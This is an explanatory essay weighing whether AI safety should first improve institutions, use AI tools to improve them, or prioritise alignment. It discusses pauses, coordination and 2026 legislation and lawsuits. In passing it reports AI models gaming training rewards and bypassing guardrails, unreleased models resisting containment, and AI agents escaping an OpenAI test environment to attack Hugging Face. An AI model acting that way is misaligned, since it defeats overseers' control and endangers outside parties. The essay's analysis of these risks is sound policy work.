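# Should AI safety strategy repair institutions before advancing AI capabilities?

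## What the question asks and the terms it uses

AI safety is the field that works to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, especially from systems powerful enough to do damage on the scale of a war or a pandemic. People in the field disagree about what to do first. Some think governments, companies and publics must get better at making decisions and coordinating before AI grows much more powerful. Others would use AI itself to help them improve, and still others think the technical problem of making AI do what people intend has to come first. Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as how quickly a regulator can change, but some of it arises because "institution" and "first" each have several meanings.

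### Institutions and their competence

An institution is a lasting set of roles, rules and norms through which a society decides and acts. An organisation is one body that works within such rules. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) gives medicine, law and education as examples of institutions, and a hospital, a court and a school as the matching organisations. In *Institutions and the Performance of Economies Over Time*, the economist Douglass North (2005) compares institutions to the rules of a game and organisations to its players. He counts written and unwritten rules as part of institutions, along with the way people enforce them.

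Most people would call a parliament an institution, but North classes legislatures and regulatory bodies as organisations. The two uses are compatible if organisations are a special kind of institution, which is how *What Are Institutions?* (Hodgson, 2006) treats them. On that account, an organisation has a boundary between members and outsiders, someone in charge, and a chain of command. A parliament is then both a set of rules for making law, which outlasts every member, and a body of people with a budget and a staff. Some institutions have no organisation behind them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* gives the English language as an example.

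The distinction affects how much money and time "repairing institutions" would take. A government can strengthen an organisation by hiring people and giving them money. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, assesses AI progress for the government. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney, head of public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimates that a fully working version of the Center would cost about $84 million a year, which is very little for a national budget. Changing the rules is slower. North describes institutional change as "overwhelmingly incremental", because existing organisations have grown up around the existing rules and depend on them to survive. A new law also works as intended only if the unwritten norms around it change too. Hodgson gives the example of a speed limit that many drivers ignore.

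Institutional competence means how well institutions foresee problems, make sound decisions, coordinate with one another and carry out what they decide. A food recall depends on all four. Inspectors notice that a batch of lettuce is making people ill, and the agency judges that the evidence is strong enough to act, warns its counterparts in other regions and gets the lettuce off the shelves. Watney divides competence into wisdom and capability. Wise institutions exercise good judgement under uncertainty and recognise what they do not know. Capable ones have the legal authority, flexible funding, technical talent and practical means to reach their goals. Watney's example of incapacity is a government that accidentally creates a loophole in its own enforcement of semiconductor export controls and leaves it open for months.

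An institution can be competent and still have bad purposes. An efficient secret police also foresees, decides, coordinates and carries out its decisions. The law professors Hartzog and Silbey therefore emphasize transparency, accountability and legitimacy, meaning that people inside and outside an institution believe in its mission and its ability to fulfil it. A reform that made a government faster by sacrificing these qualities would be hard to call a repair.

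The mini-public is an institutional device that comes up often in the debate about AI. It is a group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who study and discuss a public question. It resembles a criminal jury, except that it makes recommendations about a policy instead of deciding about one defendant. The draw normally has two stages, according to the glossary of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The authority sends invitations to a very large random sample, then draws lots again among those who volunteer, so that the final group broadly resembles the population. Members are supposed to deliberate, which means weighing evidence and looking for common ground rather than trying to win, as in a debate, or trading concessions, as in a bargain.

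The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* covers close to 300 mini-publics, about half of them local, on subjects from town planning to health. Ireland and France have held well-known national ones. *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) reports a median of 40 participants in the OECD's database, whereas the political scientist Robert Dahl, who first proposed the idea, had imagined about a thousand. Chance has a large effect in a group of 40. If 60% of the public supports a policy, support among 40 randomly chosen people will usually fall between 45% and 75% before they begin deliberating. Mini-publics matter to the argument about AI because they are a natural setting for AI-mediated deliberation, in which an AI system moderates the discussion, summarises it or drafts statements that the group may endorse.

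### Capabilities and alignment

Capabilities are what AI systems can do, as distinct from how safe or well governed they are. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably do what people intend. For example, a translation app that can turn a Polish lease into accurate English has that capability. But if its makers trained it on users' ratings, and users give better ratings to pleasant news, the app may soften the clause about losing the deposit. The fault lies in its alignment, because it could have translated the clause correctly, and a more capable app might just soften the clause more convincingly.

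Something similar happens when developers train the most advanced systems with reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards for passing tests. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more capable models become better at gaming those rewards and may bypass safety guardrails if cheating brings a higher score. Watney uses "alignment" more broadly, to include the political problem of whether society can build institutions wise enough to handle the arrival of powerful AI. The narrower, technical sense is more useful for this dispute, because in the broader sense, putting alignment first and putting institutions first would mean nearly the same thing.

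A common measure of AI capabilities is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describes the 50% time horizon as the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. Re-analysing 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found the step from 3 minutes to 30 minutes much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. The trend over time is more certain than any single estimate. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions, the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

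### Three meanings of "first"

"Should institutions come first?" can be about timing, or whether institutions improve before AI advances further or afterwards. It can be about cause and effect, or whether the quality of institutions determines how AI turns out or AI determines what becomes of institutions. It can also be about where to direct effort, such as the next million dollars or the next capable recruit. People often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another, usually by showing that institutions matter a great deal and concluding that money should go to them.

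That conclusion does not follow. In a town on a river, the planning rules about where people may build will affect flood damage over a century more than anything else does. But if the river is going to burst its banks on Friday, the town should still spend this week's money on sandbags, because nobody can change the planning rules by then.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a competent AI regulator would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 20 percentage points, and a better alignment technique would cut it by 5. A donor has $10 million. The legislation to create the regulator would probably take ten years and the danger is three years away, so spending the money on reform would raise the chance of having the regulator in time by only 1 percentage point. Spending it on research would raise the chance of having the technique in time by 10 points. The expected reduction in risk is 0.01 × 20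 = 0.2 points for the regulator and 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 points for the research. The research is therefore the better use of the money, even though the regulator would reduce the risk four times as much as the technique. The ranking would reverse if a bill were already close to passing and the same $10 million raised the regulator's chances by 5 points, because the expected reduction from reform would then be 0.05 × 20 = 1 point.

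A person's answers to the three questions can differ in other ways too. Watney wants money and talent to go into institutions now, but does not argue in the essay that AI developers should wait until those institutions are ready, so institutions get priority of effort but not priority in time. Someone else could want AI to slow down so that institutions can catch up, yet donate only to alignment research because they think other donors neglect it.

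### The three views and the state of AI

The institutions-first view holds that institutional competence should rise before AI capabilities advance much further. It usually implies slowing AI down.

On the tools-first view, people should now build AI applications that make institutions more competent, while capabilities continue to advance. These applications might forecast the effects of a policy, check whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it, or help a citizens' assembly find common ground.

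Proponents of the alignment-first view prioritize making powerful AI reliably do what people intend. They expect such AI to then transform institutions, so they think most work on institutions can come later.

All three positions concern a technology that is already powerful. METR published its latest measurements in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length, called the time horizon, doubles roughly every 3.6 months. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a model that took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, and a mathematician at Anthropic used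 an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the tests that AI models designed for them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models also find ordinary work inside the AI companies harder than benchmark tasks. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measures in-house, and 41 times as long as Google's. AI is nonetheless speeding up its own development. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's *Independent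 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot easily check that estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The companies' ability to control their models has not kept up with these advances. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these are difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

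Because AI is already powerful, "before" now means before developers train the next generation of models, release the ones they now hold back, or hand over more of AI research to AI. Institutions would have to improve while hundreds of millions of people, including some of the officials concerned, use the technology.

The three views differ on four points. The first is whether anyone can choose the order in which technologies and reforms arrive, given that companies and countries compete. The second is whether good institutions make AI safe, or AI remakes institutions, for better or worse, whatever state they are in. Hartzog and Silbey argue that current AI systems make them worse. The third is whether the tools work outside experiments as well as in them. The fourth is whether there is enough time. Governments took eighteen years after Hiroshima to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and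 Watney estimates that there was about a quarter of a century to build the nuclear era's institutions. Watney writes that researchers at AI companies now see a realistic chance that AI will begin improving itself in a continuing loop within 12 to 24 months.

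## The case for repairing institutions first

If AI could begin improving itself within a year or two, the world may not be ready to handle it. Proponents of the institutions-first view argue that institutions should improve before AI capabilities advance further, because very powerful AI will be hard to control, and governments, companies and publics regularly fail at much easier things.

### Easy reforms that do not happen

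Luke Muehlhauser made an early statement of the argument in *AGI outcomes and civilizational competence*, which he wrote in 2014 while running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on controlling advanced AI. He uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean roughly a system that could do the jobs people do, and he was most concerned about AGI that improves itself through its own research. He writes that the outcome depends on how hard such a system is to control and on whether civilisation will be competent enough to control it when it arrives.

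Muehlhauser's evidence about competence begins with a meeting where prominent people from science, technology, finance and politics discussed their favourite ideas for improving the world. One of them suggested that countries copy policies that had worked elsewhere, such as opt-out organ donation, in which people count as donors unless they object. Everyone thought the suggestion was obviously good but politically impossible, so they moved on. Muehlhauser also asked some economists how to get policymakers to adopt textbook solutions, and they laughed and said it probably couldn't be done. He concludes that this "is not a civilization that should be playing with self-improving AGIs."

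According to this argument, a society that cannot change its default for organ donation will probably fail to control a self-improving AI. Changing the default is the easier task because it takes no scientific breakthrough, and a government can change it back if the results are bad. Controlling a self-improving AI may take several breakthroughs, and there may be no second attempt.

Organ donation is a weaker example now than it was in 2014. Wales switched to an opt-out system in 2015, England and the Netherlands in 2020, and Scotland in 2021. But Spain passed its opt-out law in 1979, so England took about four decades to copy a nearby country's policy. Some of the delay may have been reasonable, because researchers still disagree about how much the default matters compared with other factors, such as trained donation coordinators in hospitals.

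Governments can also neglect an easy reform because few voters care about it, and then do much better in an emergency. The Covid-19 pandemic is evidence for both sides. Many governments reacted late despite decades of expert warnings, but companies and regulators had vaccines in use within a year. Muehlhauser's own counterexamples are that the world avoided nuclear war, if only barely, and dealt with CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. He wonders whether competence rises when a dangerous new capability makes it necessary. His pessimism is an overall judgement from many kinds of evidence, and he thinks settling the matter would take at least a book.

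### Hockey helmets and the race to build AI

Muehlhauser expects the control problem to be hard, partly for technical reasons. Getting good results from a self-improving AI seems to require progress in philosophy that safe autopilot software did not. He also compares people trying to control a cleverer system to chimpanzees trying to make humans do what chimpanzees want. He adds that engineers made air travel safe by studying many crashes, but an arms race and rapid progress could leave only a handful of chances to make AI safe before it becomes too powerful to correct.

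The reason most closely tied to institutions is what the economist Robert Frank calls a positional externality. An externality is a harm or benefit that one person's choice brings to others. It is positional when people's rewards depend on how they compare with rivals, so that one person's gain is another's loss. Frank takes his example from Thomas Schelling, who noticed that hockey players left to themselves almost never wore helmets, although nearly all of them would have voted in a secret ballot for a rule requiring them. A player without a helmet sees and hears slightly better, but that advantage disappears when nobody wears one, and all the players risk head injuries.

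Made-up numbers show why the players cannot fix this individually. Suppose a bareheaded player gains 3 points against an opponent in a helmet, who loses 3, and any bareheaded player loses 2 points for the risk of injury. If both wear helmets, both score 0. If only one does, the bareheaded player scores 3 − 2 = 1 and the other scores −3. If neither does, the advantages cancel out and both score −2. A player therefore does better bareheaded whether the opponent wears a helmet (1 instead of 0) or not (−2 instead of −3). So both players take off their helmets and score −2, when they would both have scored 0 by keeping them on.

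A fine worth more than 1 point would make wearing a helmet the better choice in either case. To impose it, the league needs only a referee who can see who is wearing a helmet, not wise players or a deep understanding of the game. Even so, when North America's National Hockey League made helmets compulsory in 1979, it exempted players who already had contracts, and the last player without a helmet retired in 1997.

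AI companies face a similar problem when they decide how long to test a model. A company that takes an extra six months may lose customers and researchers to one that doesn't. The incentive to be careful is even weaker than in hockey, because a player without a helmet mostly endangers himself, whereas a dangerous AI system would mostly harm people outside the company. In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 people at leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote under their own names that competitive pressure discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down together.

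Muehlhauser himself did not call for a halt. He expected that at least some people would find the advantage of being first too tempting to resist. He advised starting earlier and spending more on AI's dangers than on problems that civilisation handles well. Among other things, he wanted more technical safety research, which then had fewer than five full-time researchers. Doubt about civilisation's competence is therefore also a reason to put alignment first, since a technical solution might rely less on governments. Muehlhauser's premises lead to the institutions-first view only if institutions can improve in the time available.

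### Advancing wisdom before technology

Brian Tomasik, a writer whose main concern is preventing suffering, gives reasons to think more time would help. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013, last revised 2015), he argues that social science, philosophy and institutions for cooperation should advance ahead of technology. He thinks faster technology is probably harmful on balance, with many exceptions. For example, the internet made Wikipedia possible, and so helped to spread wisdom as well as power.

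Tomasik expects people with very different values to gain from a slower and more thoughtful world. In an arms race, each team has to build whatever wins, even if it falls well short of what the team wants and ignores what everyone else wants. With more time, the teams could compromise on a design they all prefer. He suggests encouraging broad education in the humanities and social sciences, and relays researcher Carl Shulman's proposal to improve public decisions through forecasting tournaments and prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. But he warns that better forecasting would also speed up technology, and that armies could use it. He also guesses that a dollar spent directly on AI's risks does more good than one spent on making society more reflective.

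In his main thought experiment, Tomasik imagines that medieval Europeans developed technology so fast that they came close to building general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would also have improved quickly, but not by as much as ours have in the centuries since. They would have built AI with worse political structures, worse social norms and less understanding of what they were doing. Most readers will be glad that this did not happen, and Tomasik suggests that people in the future might feel the same way about our building AI now.

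He adds an analogy with cooling. Crystals that grow slowly have fewer defects, and simulated annealing, a search method named after the slow cooling of metal, also works better when it cools slowly. A computer using it to find a short delivery route makes small random changes to the route. It keeps every change that shortens the route, and it keeps a change that adds *d* miles with probability e^(−d/T), where *T* is a "temperature" that falls over time. At T = 2 the computer accepts an extra mile about 61% of the time, and at T = 0.2 less than 1% of the time. It can therefore back out of a poor route early on, but it gets stuck with one if the temperature falls too quickly. Similarly, a society that has time to adjust to each level of technological power can correct its bad arrangements before the next level makes them harder to undo.

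Tomasik asks whether a given amount of growth brings more wisdom when it comes slowly. Suppose, in a simple model, that AI arrives when technology reaches level *L*, that technology grows by *g* a year, and that wisdom grows by *a* + *bg* a year, where *a* is what people learn as time passes and *bg* is what they learn from growth in technology and wealth. AI arrives after L/g years, so wisdom by then has grown by (a + bg) × L/g = aL/g + bL. Slower growth raises this total only if *a* is positive. With L = 100, a = 1 and b = 0.5, wisdom grows by 75 units before AI arrives if technology grows by 4 a year, and by 100 if technology grows by 2 a year. If *a* is −1, because democracy is decaying or war is becoming more likely, the totals are 25 and 0, so slower growth is worse.

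The Middle Ages example makes it plausible that *a* is positive over several centuries. It provides much less evidence about a two-year delay, during which a country might pass a good law or elect a worse government. Tomasik recognises that conditions could worsen. They seemed fairly good when he wrote, and he notes that waiting might mean building AI during a new cold war between the United States and China.

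Growth may also support peace. Countries that trade have more to lose by fighting, and cooperation is easier when everyone can get richer than when one side gains only at another's expense. Shulman points out that rising incomes tend to go with stable democracy. Tomasik replies that many of these benefits seem to come from being rich rather than from getting rich quickly. He concedes that the overall effect of growth is unclear, and that slower growth might even bring AI sooner if it led to a war in which armies raced to develop the technology.

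His remaining worry was that if only careful people slow down, careless ones will get there first. He guessed that if the United States slowed its technology and China did not, the harm would be small compared with the benefit of a slower world, partly because the United States sets the pace in military technology and other countries would feel less pressure to keep up. He also thought that China might match American levels of humane concern within a few decades, but that helps little if the decisive years are the next two or three.

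### Keeping mistakes reversible

The approach in Watney's 2026 essay needs no long delay, and he does not ask AI developers to halt. He wants institutions that can revise their rules, because nobody yet knows which rules will turn out to be right. Two or three years ago, he writes, AI safety researchers generally agreed that developers should include writing about alignment in a model's training data, so that the model would understand what people wanted from it. The emerging view is that developers should leave this writing out, because it can teach a model to evade the safeguards it describes. A law requiring developers to follow the earlier advice would now be doing harm.

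Watney therefore values option value, the benefit of being able to choose later, when one knows more. A tenant who pays slightly more for a lease with a break clause is buying option value. For AI, he proposes a "frontier capabilities observatory", which would use large amounts of computing power to find out the most that the strongest models can do on dangerous tasks under controlled conditions, giving society more time to prepare. He would also like an AI equivalent of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, to study both accidents and near misses.

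Such a board would have had an incident to investigate in July 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. According to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), there were hundreds of these agents and OpenAI did not discover the incident until days later. Nobody was hurt. An independent board could have established what happened and required other companies to fix the same weakness, as an airline regulator does after a near collision. That would give society more of the attempts that Muehlhauser feared it would not get. But this works only while failures stay small enough to learn from, and Watney's institutions would have no remedy for a first failure from which society could not recover.

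Watney does not expect steady progress in building these institutions. Legislatures tend to do nothing for years and then a great deal at once. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, the United States created both NASA and the defence research agency DARPA within a year. Watney wants people to draft laws now, so that after a major cyberattack politicians can use those drafts instead of panicking or adopting rules written by industry. This is fairly hopeful even for someone who thinks civilisation is incompetent, because a country that usually fails to pass good laws may still pass one after a crisis.

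### What "first" would mean in practice

The clearest recent attempt to write the institutions-first view into law is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, and instruct the US government to seek international agreements (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The regulator would be a new Department of Artificial Intelligence (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, and some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

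The official summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, makes the end of the pause depend on the new regulator being "up and running" with clear rules and a process for reviewing models. An institution therefore has to exist before development resumes, but it may not be competent. A department can open and publish rules while lacking the staff to tell a safe model from a dangerous one, and a statute cannot easily require good judgment. Another problem is that a court might decide the definition of superintelligence covers models already on sale, because it includes systems that match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so.

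*To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (Sanders, 2026), an earlier bill from March 2026, proposed halting construction until Congress enacted legislation to protect the public from AI's dangers. Data centres are large and easy to find, so a ban on building them is easier to enforce than a limit on what companies do inside them. But companies could keep training models in the data centres they already have.

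Congress has passed neither bill. Cappelletti reported in September that the superintelligence bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. Democrats won control of Congress in November (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*), but a bill would still need either the signature of President Trump, who has favoured rapid development, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

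The lawsuit that Swenson describes needs no new legislation. On 12 November 2026, four non-profits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California state court. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want the court to order the companies to stop developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop letting AI systems conduct or direct research into such systems by themselves.

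The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair competition and cite the companies' own warnings as evidence, including a 2025 estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that there is about a 25% chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". Their central complaint is that the companies cannot control what they build, which would be a reason to stop even if governments were excellent. The lawsuit uses an existing institution, and a judge could act without waiting for Congress. But any order would bind only the defendants, so developers in China and elsewhere could carry on.

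Amodei's own proposal is milder. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he calls for companies to let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access, for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and for democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He opposed a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and he could not see how anyone would use the extra time. He now believes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. He would use it mainly for alignment research, and says it would also allow time for public deliberation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still calls a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

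His question about the extra time also applies to supporters of institutional reform. A good answer would list things to finish before the pause ends, such as hiring a regulator's technical staff or setting up an accident board. "Society should become wiser" is a much weaker answer because nobody could tell from it when the pause should end.

### The coordination that a pause requires

People who want to repair institutions first argue that institutions coordinate too badly to govern powerful AI. But their plan requires the same institutions to hold back one of the most valuable technologies in the world, across rival companies and perhaps rival countries. The plan is useless unless institutions can do this, in which case they may not be so incompetent. Muehlhauser quotes a passage in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares humanity to children with a bomb, each of whom has a separate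 trigger. Bostrom thinks the chance that all of them will put the triggers down is almost negligible.

Events since the summer of 2026 support the objection. On 12 September, the four biggest AI companies all endorsed slower development within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Four days later, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed obstacles including competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from Trump. Antitrust law was another obstacle. It exists to stop companies from agreeing to give customers less, and it was not designed for a case in which less might be safer. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, AI users in Florida and California accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by publicly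 agreeing to slow down. By November, the same companies also faced a lawsuit for failing to stop.

Slowing AI development also raises the question of who can be trusted to control the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit that every company observes equally would tend to preserve the leader's advantage. Trustworthy oversight would have to come from outside the industry, and the case for repairing institutions first rests on the premise that good overseers are scarce.

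The best reply is that one narrow agreement may take much less competence than governing powerful AI permanently. Hockey players needed only a rule, not more wisdom, to start wearing helmets, and most of them wanted the rule. A temporary limit on the largest training runs would likewise involve a few companies, and the only question would be whether any of them had exceeded it. Governing powerful AI permanently would involve thousands of decisions about war, work, medicine and crime, and some mistakes could be fatal even if every other decision turned out well. The nuclear powers reached a narrow agreement in 1963, when they banned the tests that were easiest to detect from abroad but still allowed underground testing.

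Even an unreliable pause could be worth attempting. Suppose today's institutions have a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each year with powerful AI. Their chance of avoiding one for twenty years is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With better institutions and a 99% chance each year, the twenty-year chance rises to about 82%. If a two-year pause has a 64% chance of holding, and institutions reach the higher standard when it does, the overall twenty-year chance is 0.64 × 82% + 0.36 × 36%, or about 65%, compared with 36% without the pause.

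The result depends heavily on how much institutions improve. If a successful pause raises the yearly figure only to 96%, the chance over twenty years is 44%. If a broken pause also leaves careless developers in the lead, with a yearly figure of 90%, the chance after a broken pause is 12%. With both changes, the overall chance is about 33%, slightly worse than with no pause.

The agreements reached so far are narrow. Amodei's second essay mentions White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and an accord that encouraged companies to admit outside evaluators. These are useful, but a hotline doesn't require either country to give up its place in the AI race. A limit on capabilities would require each side to give up an advantage and to believe that the other had done so too, even though a secret training run is hard to detect.

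A pause also becomes harder to maintain the longer it lasts. As computers and methods improve, Muehlhauser warned, smaller and less careful teams become able to build what only a few could build before, so whoever enforces the pause has more teams to watch every year. Yet many of the reforms that supporters want are slow, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder where Watney works, objects that they may come too late to affect AI at all. The narrow-agreement reply is therefore much stronger for a two-year pause than for a twenty-year one. Two years might be enough to staff a regulator and give it clear powers, but probably not to change how a legislature makes decisions or to build trust between rival governments.

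## The case for using AI tools to improve institutions

Many institutional reforms may take longer than a pause could last, but supporters of the tools-first view think AI could speed them up. Legislatures, regulators and diplomats spend much of their time reading, forecasting and negotiating, and AI systems are getting better at all three.

### Tools for foresight, agreement and protection

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt set out this view in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very powerful AI. The essay is mainly about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its chance of a good future. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think rapid AI progress is the greatest source of that risk today but could also provide the means to deal with it. They group the most promising AI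 applications into those that help people understand a problem, agree on a response or carry it out.

"Epistemic" applications of AI, such as forecasting, help people understand a problem. Two governments will struggle to agree on a limit for AI training if one expects dangerous models next year and the other expects them in twenty years. An AI forecaster with a long public record of accurate predictions on other questions might bring their expectations closer together.

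Coordination tools could help when governments share a goal but do not trust each other. No country wants a rival's inspectors reading its laboratories' files to check for secret training runs. An AI inspector could read the files, report only whether anyone had exceeded the limit on training, and then delete everything it had seen, which a human inspector cannot do.

The remaining applications target particular dangers. Companies that make DNA to order could use AI to screen orders for sequences from pandemic viruses. AI could also automate AI safety research. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hope this might turn alignment from a problem nobody can solve in time into one that mostly requires enough computing power. These applications could protect people even if institutions stayed as they are, so someone who thinks institutional reform is hopeless can still support them. The case for using AI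 to repair institutions therefore rests on the tools for understanding and coordination.

### Getting a useful tool sooner

Companies will eventually build most valuable applications without philanthropists' help. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt doubt that anyone could speed up an important one by decades. They think a profitable or fashionable application might arrive a few weeks or months sooner, and one with no obvious customer many months or even years sooner. But a few months can matter when capabilities change quickly. The length of tasks that models can handle is now growing so fast that a tool relying on a six-month-old model can handle tasks only about a third as long as the newest models can. Finishing a protective tool a few weeks sooner might also mean that it arrives before the danger it is meant to address.

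Supporters of a tool for negotiating safety agreements between AI companies, for example, could speed up its development by starting with records of past negotiations and a test that distinguishes good agreements from bad ones. Developers can improve a model quickly once a computer can grade its work. The Go-playing program AlphaGo learned by playing against itself, which worked because the rules of Go determine who has won. Negotiations have no such rules, so a good test would be a useful contribution.

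The builders could then add scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools, divides up its work and checks its answers. Here it might make the model interview each company separately before drafting anything. The next generation of models may make that software obsolete, but it would still have been worth building if the negotiations took place before then.

The builders could also try to persuade AI companies in advance to reserve computing power for negotiation tools. As AI takes over more research, progress on an application will depend increasingly on how much computing power it gets. Finally, they could remove obstacles that have little to do with AI, such as a confusing interface, an unknown brand or a lawyer's fear that the tool will leak secrets.

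Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt emphasise that people can generally do this work unilaterally, whereas delaying a dangerous application may require a consensus. This is a large advantage over a pause, which can fail if one developer refuses to join. But this advantage applies more to building tools than to using them. Only the owners of computing power can reserve it, and both governments have to admit the AI inspector.

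In March 2025, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt estimated that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on such applications, and that the share could easily pass half once the applications became important. They expected these people to direct AI systems that would do far more work than the people could do themselves. They also thought the area had too few people for its importance, and that newcomers could work in parallel instead of competing for a few influential positions, as they might in politics. They did not calculate the 30%, so it is better evidence of how neglected they thought the area was than of how many people it could usefully employ.

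The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours is more cautious. Its *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* suggests that a few hundred particularly thoughtful and entrepreneurial people should enter the area at this stage, because it is unclear which work will help and some of it could do harm. The two recommendations may be closer than they look, because if 2,000 people worked on existential risk, 30% of them would be 600.

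### Whether there is a threshold of competence

Raymond Douglas makes a more ambitious argument in *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*, which he published on the forum LessWrong in July 2025. He suggests that massively improving how society reasons and coordinates might deserve even higher priority than technical alignment. Almost nobody wants the world to end, he argues, so if people end it themselves, it will be because they reasoned badly, failed to act together or lost control of their institutions. Above some level of competence, society could largely eliminate the existential risks it creates, perhaps permanently. He expects the same progress that makes AI dangerous to make unprecedented improvements in competence possible. A society above that level of competence could put off building superintelligent AI until it knew how to do so safely.

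Commenters on LessWrong questioned each step. One pointed out that ignorance could cause a catastrophe. In the commenter's deliberately absurd example, the first AI able to prove a famous conjecture in computer science would, by default, eat the Sun. A civilisation that had not discovered this could coordinate perfectly and still build the AI.

Douglas replied that he had glossed over a lot and was unsure what to call the quality he wants society to improve, though he thinks it is narrower than getting better at everything. His argument can still hold despite the objection if competence includes recognising how much one does not know, because people who suspect a danger can agree to go slowly and look for it. But this raises the level of competence society needs, and means it also needs a scientific understanding of AI, which alignment research helps provide.

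Douglas acknowledges another weakness in the claim that nobody wants catastrophe. Some people would accept a substantial risk from misaligned AI in exchange for medical advances that came soon enough to save them or their families. They don't want the world to end, but they might still choose the gamble after careful thought, so better reasoning would not settle the disagreement.

Even if every catastrophe came from incompetence, society might not be able to become competent enough to prevent them. A good enough sailor might have avoided every shipwreck in history, but no real sailor could be that good. One commenter also doubted that society could ever finish improving its competence, and called the work an infinite endeavour. Douglas agreed, and now thinks the feasible goal is a tipping point after which society can keep solving new problems as they arise.

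The work has to continue because society needs to keep reducing the risk of catastrophe, although it does not need to be perfectly safe at any particular moment. A constant 1% risk each year would leave about a 37% chance of surviving a century and less than a 1% chance of surviving five centuries. If the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth every year, the yearly risks add up to 0.01/(1 − 0.9), or 10%, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 90%.

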